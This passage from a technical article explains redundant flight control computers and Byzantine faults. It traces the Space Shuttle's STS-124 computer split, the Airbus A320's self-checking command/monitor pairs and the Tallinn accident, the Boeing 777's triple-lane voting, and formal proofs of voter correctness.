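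The Shuttle's rules for handling errors made this worse. As the IBM team explained them to Spector and Gifford, the computers bypassed a source of data after two consecutive errors if at least two computers had detected the same error. If only one had detected it, they excluded that computer. This rule is sensible if an error detected by only one computer always means that its receiver is bad. With a weak transmitter, the rule excludes healthy computers one after another, starting with the one whose receiver is least sensitive. If the software still followed this rule in 2008, the rule would explain the first two splits.

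A similar failure had occurred in a laboratory about 25 years earlier. A technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data bus, and signals reflected from them formed a standing wave, strong at some points along the wire and weak at others. Two computers happened to be at strong points and two at weak ones, so the four split two against two. In the 1984 interview, an IBM manager had mentioned such a split as one reason to engage the backup and said his team had never seen one.

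Driscoll doubts that switching to the backup would have helped on STS-124. The backup's different software protected against programming errors, but the fault was in a unit that supplied the data.

### Why three computers cannot agree

Driscoll and his colleagues define a Byzantine fault as any fault that shows different symptoms to different observers, and a Byzantine failure as the resulting loss of agreement in a system that needs it. A sensor that sends the same absurd value to every computer does not have a Byzantine fault, and a simple majority vote can reject the value.

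Suppose that computer A reads the angle of attack and sends it to computers B and C. To guard against a bad message, B and C then tell each other what they received. One of the three computers may be faulty, and nobody knows which. The system has to meet two conditions: healthy computers must end up with the same value, and if A is healthy, that value must be the one A sent. Consider three possible situations, with angles in degrees:

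| Faulty computer | A sends to B | A sends to C | C reports to B | B reports to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 4 | 19 (false) | 4 |
| A | 4 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| B | 19 | 19 | 19 | 4 (false) |

When C is faulty, B receives 4 from A and a report of 19 from C. B has to choose 4, because A is healthy and sent 4. When A is faulty, B receives the same two messages, so it cannot distinguish the two situations and has to choose 4 again.

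C has the same difficulty. When B is faulty, C receives 19 from A and a report of 4 from B, and must use 19. When A is faulty, C receives the same messages, so it must again use 19. But B uses 4 in that case, so the two healthy computers disagree. More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty computer can keep its false reports consistent.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to the other three, and each of them forwards the value it received to the other two. B, C and D now hold three values each and take the majority. If A is faulty and sends 4 to B, 4 to C and 19 to D, all three hold two 4s and a 19, and choose 4. If A sends three different values, they all hold the same three and can apply a fixed rule, such as taking the middle one. If A is working correctly and sends 4, but D is faulty and forwards 19 to B and 7 to C, B and C still have two 4s each.

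In general, surviving m Byzantine faults takes at least 3m + 1 computers. To see why 3m are too few, suppose some method worked for six computers with two faults. Three computers could then each simulate two of the six. If one of the three failed, it would corrupt only the two it was simulating, and the method would still work. The three computers would therefore reach agreement despite a fault, which the example shows is impossible. The same argument works for any m.

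Lala and Harper list three further conditions for tolerating m simultaneous faults. The computers need 2m + 1 separate communication paths between them, they must exchange inputs in m + 1 rounds, and they must stay synchronised within a known limit. Tolerating one fault takes four computers, three paths and two rounds, while tolerating two simultaneous faults takes seven computers, five paths and three rounds.

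The general result came from work on SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental aircraft control computer that the research institute SRI International developed for NASA in the 1970s. Its processors exchanged results and voted on them in software, so the designers needed to know how many processors would guarantee agreement. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport of SRI published the proof in 1980. In a second paper in 1982, they described the problem as one of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some may be traitors. Engineers at the Draper Laboratory had already found the 3m + 1 rule in 1973 after seeing clocks fail in this way, but Lala and Harper admit that they did not realise it also applied to data.

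The rule applies when a computer can misreport what it received. If A adds a signature that no other computer can forge, C can pass on A's message but cannot falsify it. When A sends 4 to B and 19 to C, B and C can each see that A signed two different values, and both can switch to an agreed default. Three computers are then enough to tolerate one fault.

### Limiting the problem without more computers

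The Shuttle's four computers were enough to meet the 3m + 1 standard, and Lala and Harper wrote in 1994 that it came "very close" to meeting all the conditions. It also had the necessary connections, but it used the two-round exchange only for some inputs that its designers considered critical, while the theory requires it for all inputs. NASA similarly concludes from the STS-124 failure that four computers would have been enough with correctly designed error handling.

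Existing computers can therefore often be protected by improving how they exchange messages, but the protection may be lost if one of them fails. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) points out that a four-way system can identify one Byzantine fault but a three-way system generally cannot, so a four-way system that has lost a computer is no longer protected. Designers then have to argue that no credible Byzantine fault could occur.

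Driscoll recommends pairs of processors that check each other and shut down when their outputs differ. Other computers then receive either a correct message or nothing, so they do not have to vote to exclude a faulty computer. He considers such voting dangerous because a Byzantine fault can cause healthy computers to be excluded.

Another method is to place a guardian in the middle of the network to block messages slightly outside the specification. Experiments on TTP/C, a data network developed for cars and later used in aerospace, showed why this might be necessary. Researchers bombarded its control chips with heavy ions to cause random errors. Some chips began transmitting slightly too early, and units with fast clocks accepted their messages while units with slow clocks rejected them. The network split into two groups that no longer communicated with each other. Units in the smaller group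 were supposed to stop transmitting, but in several tests the faulty chip remained active and kept dividing the others until the whole system failed. A guardian could prevent this, though NASA notes that the guardian would itself need exhaustive testing.

Allowing healthy computers to differ slightly does not avoid the problem. Suppose three sensors read +2, about 0 and −2, and a computer permanently replaces a sensor's reading with zero once it differs from the middle reading by more than 2.2. If one computer samples the middle sensor at +0.3, it rejects the −2. If another samples it a moment later at −0.3, it rejects the +2. When the middle sensor later falls to −2.1, the first computer has readings of +2, 0 and −2.1 and selects the middle value, 0. The second has 0, −2 and −2.1 and selects −2. The two computers now disagree although every sensor is within its normal range. NASA describes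 this weakness in a widely used form of mid-value selection.

### How often Byzantine faults occur

Lala and Harper report that incorrect distribution of sensor data caused at least one redundant computer to fail in flight. They argue that such odd failures are too common to dismiss, and they disagree with engineers who say that computers built to survive Byzantine faults are overdesigned because these faults do not occur in real life.

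Lala and Harper also argue that a designer who excludes Byzantine faults has to prove that they are extremely rare, which requires a long and expensive study of everything that could go wrong in each part. If the design allows for arbitrary faults, the designer only has to show that the system has enough computers, connections and rounds of messages. Since critical systems usually have three or four channels anyway, Lala and Harper expect the changes needed to tolerate these faults to cost less than proving that they are rare.

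Driscoll explains why designers might honestly believe that these faults never happen. He estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has spent less than 5,000 hours working directly with real systems, while the requirements concern failures that may occur once in ten million or a billion hours. The fleet of a popular airliner flies that designer's 5,000 hours within a few days. Designers also see few of the units that fail, since by his estimate 90% of failures are temporary and the units never go back to the manufacturer.

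His cases and NASA's prove that Byzantine faults happen, but they don't establish how often. The Shuttle's history allows a rough estimate. Even if all five orbiters had been powered continuously for the program's 30 years of flights, they would have accumulated only about 1.3 million hours. One complete loss of agreement in that time suggests a rate closer to one in a million hours than one in a billion. A single event is weak evidence for any precise figure, and an airliner's electronics might do better or worse. But to ignore such faults under the 10^-9 limit, a designer would have to show that they were roughly a thousand times rarer than on the Shuttle.

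## The Airbus A320: paired computers that check each other

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with the kind of self-checking computers that Driscoll recommends. Five of them control pitch and roll: two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs). Elevators on the tail raise and lower the nose, and ailerons near the wingtips roll the aircraft. Spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to reduce lift, which slows the aircraft or helps roll it. Some descriptions list seven flight control computers because they include two flight augmentation computers, which control the rudder.

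Each ELAC or SEC is a command/monitor pair of processors in one box, each with its own memory, power supply and program. The command side moves the control surfaces, while the monitor side makes its own calculation and can shut the computer off. One computer at a time controls a given surface, without a majority vote among the five, and if it shuts itself off, another takes its place.

*Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes how the design developed at Aérospatiale, Airbus's French partner. Concorde already had analog electrical controls with a mechanical backup. The Airbus A310 of the early 1980s had digital controls, but only for surfaces the crew could manage without. On the A320, the digital system had to keep working throughout every flight. In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (2026), Traverse,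 one of the engineers, stresses that Airbus used a proven architecture and started testing with pilots early, on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

### One fault, from disagreement to takeover

In normal flight, ELAC 2 controls both elevators. Suppose the correct elevator angle is 2 degrees, but a fault makes the computer's command side calculate 12. The monitor side, with its own inputs and program, calculates 2.1. It also has its own elevator position sensor, so it can detect an actuator that does not follow a correct command.

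The difference of 9.9 degrees is well above the permitted threshold. Because it might be a brief disturbance, the computer shuts off only if the difference lasts for a set period, the confirmation time. Relays then cut the computer's outputs, and a valve puts its actuator on standby. The pair stops even if the fault is in the monitor.

A working computer continuously signals that it is healthy. When ELAC 2's signal stops, ELAC 1 is already running, so it takes over almost instantly, with at most a small jerk of the surfaces. If ELAC 1 fails too, control normally passes to SEC 2 and, if SEC 2 fails, to SEC 1. SEC 3 controls only spoilers.

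Each elevator has two hydraulic actuators. One usually moves the elevator while the other follows and damps its motion. Three separate hydraulic systems, green, yellow and blue, supply the actuators. The arrangement below comes from the Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214* (2019). The stabiliser in the last column is the large horizontal tail surface the elevators are attached to. It pivots slowly to keep the aircraft in balance.

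| Computer, in normal order | Left elevator | Right elevator | Stabiliser motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELAC 2 | green | yellow | No. 1 |
| ELAC 1 | blue | blue | No. 2 |
| SEC 2 | green | yellow | No. 3 |
| SEC 1 | blue | blue | No. 2 |

When ELAC 1 replaces ELAC 2, the aircraft also switches to different actuators and a different hydraulic supply. This handover works whether the fault was in the computer, a valve or the hydraulics. A computer can also stop performing one function and continue performing others, so an ELAC that has lost pitch control may still move the ailerons.

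On the Space Shuttle, four commands reached the actuator together and three could overpower a wrong one, whereas on the A320 a wrong command acts alone until the computer's own monitor stops it. The advantage of the A320's design is that even the last working pair can detect its own errors, because it does not need other computers to check it. Briere and colleagues write that the aircraft can fly safely on a single computer.

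The cost is that a pair stops more often than a single processor would. If each side fails with a probability of 10^-4 per hour, the pair stops with a probability of about 2 × 10^-4. Four pairs can control the elevators, and if their failures were independent, the probability of losing all four within the same hour would be

(2 × 10^-4)⁴ = 1.6 × 10^-15.

This is so far below 10^-9 that, in practice, only shared causes matter.

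A monitor can also have a latent failure, which leaves the command side unchecked. To limit how long this can last, the A320's computers test themselves whenever the aircraft is powered up, which happens at least once a day.

### Choosing the threshold and the delay

The two sides of an A320 computer never agree exactly, even when both are healthy. They use different sensors, and their clocks are not synchronised, so they read the same changing quantity at slightly different moments. If the commanded elevator angle is changing by 30 degrees per second and one side runs 20 milliseconds behind the other, their results differ by

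30 × 0.02 = 0.6 degrees.

A threshold of half a degree would then treat an ordinary manoeuvre as a fault, while a threshold of 5 degrees would miss a permanent error of 4 degrees. The confirmation time involves a similar trade-off. If a faulty command drives the elevator at 30 degrees per second, a confirmation time of 0.1 seconds lets the elevator move 3 degrees before the computer shuts off, and 0.5 seconds lets it move 15 degrees, half of its full upward travel. But with a very short confirmation time, a momentary electrical disturbance could disconnect a healthy computer.

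Lala and Harper criticised this kind of threshold. To avoid false alarms, Airbus's engineers allow for sensor errors, small differences in how mechanics adjust the controls, and the timing difference between the two sides. They then calculate how the largest errors that could escape detection would affect the aircraft's handling and structure, because the aircraft has to tolerate any error that its computers cannot detect.

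Airbus has a reason to keep making its jam test more sensitive. A surface that jams away from its proper position adds drag and load, so detecting smaller jams sooner lets designers use a lighter structure. *A Method for Actuator Lock-in-place Failure Detection* (Cieslak, Efimov and colleagues, 2014) compared Airbus's existing test with a new one for the elevator of the larger A380. The existing test missed jams at 6 of 14 positions, all near the neutral position, where a jam does the least harm. The new method, which also compares how fast the command and the surface are moving, detected jams at all 14 positions and gave no false alarms in about ten hours of recorded flight data. The detection result is promising, but ten hours of data can reveal only false alarms that occur very often. Airbus has since had another new detection method certified on the A350, according to *Signal and model-based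 fault detection for aircraft systems*.

### Different computers and separate supplies

A pair protects against a fault in one of its sides. To protect against a common-mode failure, Airbus made the ELAC and the SEC different. Thomson-CSF built the ELAC around the Motorola 68010 processor, while SFENA and Aérospatiale built the SEC around the Intel 80186. Different teams designed the two computers to different functional specifications. Within each computer, the command and monitor sides also run different software. The aircraft therefore has four software packages where, as Briere and colleagues put it, "functionally, one would suffice".

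If the same programming error affected both sides of a computer, they could agree on a wrong command and drive a surface to the end of its travel. Different software on the two sides makes this less likely. The differences between the ELAC and the SEC are meant to prevent one error from shutting down every computer. The SEC also has simpler software, with fewer functions that could go wrong. Despite having four different packages, Airbus developed each to the strictest software standard.

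The separation is incomplete. The two sides of each computer have essentially the same hardware design, so a processor flaw could affect both. The two ELACs are identical, and a weakness in one version of the ELAC led Airbus to recall thousands of aircraft in 2025. The companies have also become less separate. Thales' *Flight Control Systems and Computers* lists both the ELAC and the SEC as company products, although common ownership does not make the two designs more alike.

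*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes two failures in service that show the dissimilarity has been useful. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both ELACs stopped. A batch of these computers contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. On an A340, an unusual failure of one component stopped all three identical primary computers until they were reset. In both cases the other type of computer was still available. Both failures began in hardware, so they support using different components but provide little evidence about the benefit of separately written software.

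Airbus also separated the equipment physically, in case an engine burst or a fire destroyed part of the aircraft. It put the computers in three locations and ran some of the wires to the actuators under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment. Wires for monitoring follow different routes from wires for control. Any one of the three hydraulic systems is enough to control the aircraft. If all the engines stop, a small turbine drops into the airflow and pressurises one of the hydraulic systems. Two separate electrical networks normally power the computers, and an emergency generator and batteries provide backup power for some of the computers.

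### From normal law to mechanical backup

In the A320's normal law, moving the sidestick forward or back commands a load factor rather than an elevator angle. Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 g in steady level flight. Moving the sidestick sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers work out the surface movements and also adjust the stabiliser, so the pilot does not have to trim the aircraft by hand.

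Normal law includes envelope protection, which sets limits that the pilot cannot exceed with the stick. Briere and colleagues list the main limits as a load factor between −1 and +2.5 g, a nose attitude between 15 degrees down and 30 degrees up, and a bank angle of about 65 degrees. The computers also limit the angle of attack to prevent a stall, and act against excessive speed. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft at the limit. Airbus's engineers argued that this lets pilots react without hesitation, but limiting the pilot's authority was controversial when the A320 was introduced.

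If too many computers or sensors fail, the aircraft changes to a simpler control law:

| Control law | Pitch | Roll | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stick commands load factor | Stick commands roll rate | Full |
| Alternate | Stick commands load factor | Stick moves ailerons and spoilers directly | Reduced or none |
| Direct | Stick moves elevators directly, pilot trims by hand | Stick moves ailerons and spoilers directly | None |
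| Mechanical backup | Trim wheel moves the stabiliser | Pedals move the rudder | None |

Only the ELACs contain normal law. If both lose pitch control, a SEC takes over in alternate law, which changes to direct law when the pilots lower the landing gear.

Computers that are working properly may also have to leave normal law because they lack reliable data. The A320 has three air data inertial reference units, and normal law needs at least two independent sources that agree. With only one unit working, the computers can partly check it against a separate accelerometer, but warnings replace the envelope protection. With none, the aircraft is in direct law. The designers accepted poorer handling in return for a law that depends on less information.

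Losing normal law is not usually an emergency. On 27 July 2016, an A320 flying from Crete to London changed to alternate law at 34,000 feet, and its autopilot disconnected. Water had probably entered a position sensor on the stabiliser and frozen, damaging a small gear. The crew continued to London without further trouble, according to Britain's accident investigators, the AAIB.

If the computers cannot move the elevators at all, the pilot still has a mechanical backup. Hydraulic pressure holds the elevators in the neutral position, and the pilot controls pitch with the engines and a wheel connected by cable to the stabiliser's actuator. The stabiliser still needs hydraulic power from the green or yellow system. This backup is possible because Airbus kept enough natural stability in the aircraft. The engineers estimated that moving the centre of gravity further back would save little, and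 it would have required artificial stabilisation.

The backup is meant to keep the aircraft flying while the crew restarts the computers. Airbus did not count it towards certification, according to the slides of an earlier talk, also called *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2004), so the electrical system had to meet the 10^-9 limit without it.

### Healthy computers shut off at Tallinn

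On 28 February 2018, an A320 lost elevator control from all four computers during a training flight at Tallinn, Estonia. Students were practising touch-and-goes, in which the aircraft lands and takes off again without stopping. The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau found that two unrelated problems had combined.

After each landing, the computers automatically returned the stabiliser to zero. The instructor held the trim wheel to stop it at the right position for take-off, as Airbus's procedure allowed. A mechanism should then have pressed three switches to signal that a pilot had taken control. On this aircraft it did not always press them properly, probably because it contained oil almost twice as viscous as the specified type. Without the signal, the computers could not distinguish the instructor's action from a runaway stabiliser, so the active ELAC stopped controlling pitch.

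This happened several times that day, and the crew reset the computers nine times. They missed one fault in ELAC 1, which left that computer unable to control pitch for more than an hour. During the last touch-and-go, ELAC 2 also stopped controlling pitch, and SEC 2 took over.

A few seconds earlier, the left main wheels had bounced off the runway for about one second. The SECs use different control laws on the ground and in the air, and each side of a SEC changes to its flight law if it detects that the wheels on one side of the aircraft have been unloaded for more than 1.02 seconds. The two sides received this information from different units at different moments, so one measured a bounce just over the limit and the other just under it. They calculated elevator movements in opposite directions, and SEC 2 shut off its elevator control. SEC 1, which had the same logic and data, failed in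 the same way almost simultaneously.

The aircraft lifted off slowly, reached 48 feet, then sank until its engines hit the runway. It then climbed to 1,590 feet and dived to about 600 feet. The crew began to use the trim wheel 36 seconds after the warning that only manual trim was available. They turned back, but both engines failed on the approach and the aircraft landed 150 metres short of the runway. Two of the seven people on board had minor injuries, and the aircraft was beyond repair.

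Investigators later tested all five computers and found no defect that could explain the accident, so the comparisons meant to remove faulty computers had removed healthy ones. Two causes were enough to disable four of the computers, because the ELACs shared one faulty set of switches and the SECs shared one design error.

The error in the SECs could remain hidden because they rarely control the elevators during a landing. A one-second bounce is not unusual, but it matters only if both ELACs have already lost pitch control. Airbus's safety assessment did not include the error because nobody knew of it. The assessment classed the loss of both elevators as hazardous rather than catastrophic, because test pilots had been able to approach and land in mechanical backup. At Tallinn the failure happened just as the aircraft was about to lift off, and the crew had no training for that situation.

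The investigators also checked Airbus's calculation with the instructor's action on the trim wheel included. The probability still met the limit, but such calculations leave out design errors like the one in the SECs. According to the list of actions reproduced in Mentour Pilot's *Recommendations*, Airbus afterwards began changing the software of both computer types, including how the two sides of a SEC agree on whether the aircraft is on the ground.

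### The A330, A340 and A380

The A330 and A340 of the early 1990s kept the command/monitor pairs but rearranged their functions. They have three primary and two secondary computers, which also control the rudder, for a total of five instead of the A320's seven. At first, a tool generated part of the primary computers' software from engineers' diagrams, using different translators for the command and monitor sides. Programmers wrote the secondary computers' software by hand to keep the two types different. Airbus later used automatic coding for both types, with separate tools.

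On the A340-600, a longer version that entered service in 2002, pitch control passes from the first primary computer to the second, and then to the two secondary ones. Traverse and colleagues write that three of these four would have been enough for safety. The fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one computer out of order. This version also has an electrical connection to the rudder in place of the earlier mechanical one.

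Keeping the computers different has become harder because fewer companies make suitable electronic components. Two design teams choosing independently might pick the same part, so Airbus now has them agree on different parts. On the A380, the primary computers use PowerPC processors and the secondary computers use SHARC processors. Airbus also put the command and monitor sides of each primary computer in separate boxes.

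The larger change on the A380 was in the power that moves the control surfaces. Earlier Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had three hydraulic systems, while the A380 has two and adds electrically powered actuators. An electro-hydrostatic actuator contains its own electric motor, pump and small supply of fluid, so it needs a power cable but no connection to the aircraft's hydraulic pipes. If both hydraulic systems fail, these actuators can still move control surfaces. The A380 therefore has dissimilar power sources as well as dissimilar computers, although Airbus's engineers noted that the new actuators could fail in new ways. The last-resort backup is also electrical, replacing the A320's mechanical cables.

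## The Boeing 777: three computers with three processors each

The Boeing 777 entered service in June 1995 with three primary flight computers that vote on every command, whereas the A320 relies on computers that check themselves. Each 777 computer, called a channel, contains three processors, called lanes, that do the same calculation in parallel. If one lane makes an error, the other two in its channel outvote it, and if a whole channel fails, two channels are left.

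Boeing engineer Ying Chin Yeh described the design in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (1998). Its central idea is to have three of every hardware resource: computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. However, the aircraft has four of the units that drive the actuators. The numbers below come from *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by another Boeing engineer.

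| Part | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Primary flight computers | 3, with 3 lanes each | Calculate commands for the control surfaces |
| Flight control data buses | 3 | Carry data between the computers and other units |
| Actuator control electronics (ACEs) | 4 | Read the pilot's controls and drive the actuators |
| Dedicated power supplies | 3 | Supply the computers and ACEs |
| Actuators | 3 on the rudder, 2 on each elevator and aileron | Move the surfaces |

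Boeing divided the 777's actuators among four ACEs, so losing one disables some actuators, but the pilot notices little or no difference in handling. Some simplified drawings show only three ACEs, one for each computer.

The spare lanes also let airlines postpone repairs. A 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes, provided they are in different computers, and for one day with an entire computer out of order.

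### From the control column to the elevator

Suppose the pilot pulls back the control column to raise the nose.

1. Sensors measure how far the column has moved. The ACEs convert the measurements into digital values and send them over the buses to all three computers.
2. In each computer, all three lanes calculate an elevator command and compare their results. One of them, the master lane, transmits the result. If a lane's result is wrong, the other two declare it failed.
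3. Each computer reads the commands that the other two have calculated. It takes the middle of the three values and sends that to the ACEs.
4. Each ACE converts the command into an analog signal and drives its actuator until the elevator reaches the right position.

The three computers are not synchronised, so even healthy ones produce slightly different commands. Jackson (1996) explains in a Boeing patent, *Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter*, that synchronisation would have made the commands match more closely, but the link needed for it could have spread one computer's fault to all three. The system would also have needed another way to work if synchronisation failed.

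If each actuator followed a different computer, these small differences would make the actuators push against each other. The Shuttle's designers used such a force fight to overpower wrong commands, but Boeing votes on the commands before they reach the actuators. Boeing's earlier autopilots, on the 747, 757 and 767, also selected the middle value mechanically. *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions* (Yeh, 2007) describes this as less reliable and more expensive than electronic selection.

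All the actuators on a 777 surface normally work at once, so each can be smaller than if it had to move the surface alone. Small differences in adjustment can make them push against each other even when they receive the same command. Pressure sensors in the actuators detect this, and the computers adjust each actuator's command slightly until the pressures match. If one elevator actuator fails, its ACE lets it move with the surface while damping the motion. If both fail, the system locks the elevator hydraulically to keep it from fluttering.

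### Why the middle value is better than the average

Suppose the correct elevator command is 2 degrees. The left and centre computers are healthy and command 1.9 and 2.1 degrees. The right computer's command drifts away and then jumps to 20 degrees, representing a hardover.

| State of the right computer | Left | Centre | Right | Middle value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
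| Slight drift | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Larger drift | 1.9 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Hardover | 1.9 | 2.1 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |

The average moves by a third of the error, so a large enough error can move it anywhere. The middle value changes by only 0.1 degrees. When one of the three commands is faulty, the middle value always stays within the range of the two healthy ones. If the faulty command is above both, the middle value is the higher healthy command, and if it is below both, the middle value is the lower one. If the faulty command lies between them, the voter may select it, but it is then no further from the correct value than a healthy command could be.

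Mid-value selection therefore limits the effect of the bad command immediately, so the monitor can take as long as it needs to determine whether the computer is faulty and should be excluded.

The method also limits the harm from a Byzantine fault in one computer. If the right computer sent +20 to one voter and −20 to another, the voters would select 2.1 and 1.9 respectively, which are no further apart than the healthy computers' commands.

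The voter could fail, and one computer can command half of the primary control surfaces. According to Yeh, Boeing therefore set a limit of 10^-10 per hour for such failures. A monitor checks whether each voter's output agrees with the selection rule and switches the voter off if it does not. Jackson argues that the voter is simple enough for engineers to test all its functions, which they cannot do for a commercial processor.

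### When only two values remain

With two values there is no middle. The 777 handles this differently for sensor readings and for commands.

The computers receive height above the ground from three radio altimeters and use the middle reading. If one altimeter has failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers reject both, and the functions that need radio height do without it. Averaging readings of 200 and 500 feet, for example, would give 350 feet, which would be wrong whichever altimeter was right. NASA notes that early plans for the Shuttle called for averaging the last two readings, although the planned method included discarding readings that differed too much.

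An elevator needs some command all the time, so the computers cannot simply discard the last two. In Jackson's patent, the voter uses its previous output as the third value. Suppose the right computer is already off, the last output was 2.1 degrees, and the left computer now goes hardover to 20 degrees. The centre computer is still correct:

| Step | Centre (correct) | Left (failed) | Previous output | New output |
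|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | 2.1 | 20 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The pilot pulls back | 5.0 | 20 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| The pilot eases off | 1.0 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The hardover never reaches the elevator, whereas an average would have moved the elevator to about 11 degrees at once. But in the last step the output stays at 5 degrees when the correct command is 1, because the failed value is stuck high and the output can follow the healthy computer up but not down. Limiting the failure this way gives the monitor time to exclude the failed computer, but the pilot does not have full control until then. Once only one command is left, the voter uses the command from its own computer.

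This situation should be rare because each computer has three lanes. If the left computer's error comes from a single lane, its other two lanes can identify the error even when the right computer has already failed. The vote between computers is mainly needed for faults that affect a whole channel.

### One program for nine processors

Boeing planned to have different software in the computers. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that three teams at GEC-Avionics, the British company that built the computers, began writing separate programs. According to a source close to the company, the teams asked Boeing to clarify its specification so often that the work slowed, and Boeing finally had one team write a single program for all three computers.

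That explanation rests on a single unnamed source, and Boeing declined to be interviewed for the article. A book reviewer published by the University of Bielefeld accuses the newspaper's reporter of years of unbalanced coverage of the company.

If the source was right, there is reason to doubt how much protection three programs would have provided. All three teams had to get answers to their questions from Boeing, and one wrong answer could have put the same error into every program.

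Boeing instead used a different processor in each of a computer's three lanes: an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050. The code is written in the language Ada, and a separate compiler translates it into each processor's own instructions. If the Intel chip gets a rare calculation wrong, the Intel lane will be wrong in all three computers, but the other two lanes in each computer will outvote it. The same applies to an error in one of the compilers. Yeh (2005), in *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, therefore calls the design "fail-operational to generic errors", meaning that it keeps working when such a shared flaw appears.

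This does not protect against errors in the Ada program or in Boeing's specification, because all nine lanes have them. On several early test flights, the computers shut down all rudder control although the rudder was working, because its measured position differed from the command by more than a set limit. The program's writers had not allowed for how much the tail bends when the rudder moves, which put the measurement off by about 2 degrees. Every lane applied the same limit, so no vote could have prevented the shutdown. Boeing fixed this by widening the limit.

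Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp cite a worse example from spaceflight. The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the program to handle, which shut down the backup unit and then the active one, and the rocket was lost.

Different processors also cannot correct bad data from a unit that supplies all of them. In 2005, according to Johnson and Holloway, software on a Malaysia Airlines 777 let readings from an accelerometer known to be faulty reach the flight computers.

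The single program was still difficult to finish. At one stage, running all three computers together crashed the data bus. In the spring of 1994, a few months before the first flight, GEC-Avionics still could not start all three together and keep them running for long. The final version arrived in April 1995, 11 months late and four weeks before Boeing delivered the first aircraft. The FAA certified the 777 that month, but its software expert, Mike DeWalt, told The Seattle Times, "To say the software is safe, I cannot tell you that." He could only confirm that the developers had followed the agency's procedures.

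### Flying without the computers

The 777 can fly without the common program, which is its main protection against an error in that program. In direct mode, the ACEs operate without the three computers. Each ACE reads the positions of the pilot's controls and moves its actuators accordingly, using mainly analog circuits.

Besides direct mode, the system has a normal mode and a secondary mode. Normal mode includes all the control laws and envelope protection. Secondary mode still uses the computers but drops the protection, for example when the aircraft has lost all its speed and altitude data. The aircraft handles much the same in direct mode as in secondary mode, and Bartley writes that it can fly in secondary mode for a long time.

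The ACEs change to direct mode automatically if all three computers fail or the data buses stop working. They may not do so if all three computers agree on a wrong command, because the comparisons then find no fault. In that case the pilot has to recognise the problem and press a disconnect switch on the overhead panel. Direct mode therefore protects better against a program that stops than against one that suddenly drives a surface the wrong way.

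The pilots keep some control even after a complete electrical failure. Cables connect the pilot's wheel to two spoiler panels, and levers in the cockpit control the stabiliser mechanically. With these, the crew can keep the aircraft gliding straight and level while they restore power.

### Proving that a voter is correct

A voter is small enough to be proved correct mathematically. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone tries, a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. Researchers have not proved the whole 777 system correct in this way, but two projects show what is possible for similar logic.

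In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), Backes, Cofer and colleagues studied a system with four computers that NASA had designed for a simulated airliner. They translated its written requirements into logic and used a program called a model checker to look for any sequence of events that would violate them. They proved two properties of the whole system:

- the average of the four signals sent to an actuator stays within fixed limits, however many units fail
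- the number of valid signals never increases, so failed ones cannot return.

The average matters because the four signals apply force to the surface together. When one computer fails, its signal becomes zero and the others multiply theirs by 4/3. If the correct signal is 6, the three remaining computers each send 8, and the average is still

(0 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 6.

The multiplication could also make a signal dangerously large if the computers counted the failures wrongly, so a proof that the average has a limit is useful, though much weaker than a proof that the aircraft remains controllable. NASA originally required a certain standard of handling after one or two failures. Test pilots judge handling by feel, and the researchers could not express the requirement in logic, so they replaced it with these two properties.

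The proof assumes that all the computers run on the same clock and that each component meets its own requirements. The second assumption did not always hold. In one case the design for selecting sensor data violated its written requirement, and NASA's experts decided that the requirement was wrong, not the design.

The errors the project found may have been its most valuable result. Under one requirement, a computer had to multiply a failed actuator command by zero; under another, it had to multiply by one if its data link to the other computers had failed. Nobody had specified what to do if both failures occurred. The engineers who wrote the requirements missed the contradiction, and so did Backes and colleagues when they translated them, but their software detected it.

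AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, went further and produced a working program with a proof that it is correct. Their voter chooses among any number of redundant sensors. They checked each step of the proof with a proof assistant called Rocq and generated the voter's code from the verified design. India's space agency partly funded the work, which relates to a rocket meant to carry people.

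The proof includes an exact statement of which faults a voter can detect. Suppose a healthy sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees. Two healthy sensors can then differ by 0.2, so the voter cannot treat a difference of that size as a fault. Now suppose that one sensor reads 2.3 degrees and all the others read 2.1. If the true angle is 2.2, every sensor is healthy. If it is 2.0, the first sensor is wrong by 0.3 and is therefore faulty. The readings are the same in both cases, so no voter can tell whether the first sensor is faulty.

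AP and colleagues proved that their voter does as well as this limit allows. Any sensor it declares faulty is wrong by more than 0.1 degrees, and any it accepts is wrong by no more than 0.3 degrees. To classify every sensor, it needs a healthy majority, which means at least three sensors if one may have an undetected fault and at least five if two may. With fewer, it can leave a sensor unclassified to avoid permanently excluding a healthy one.

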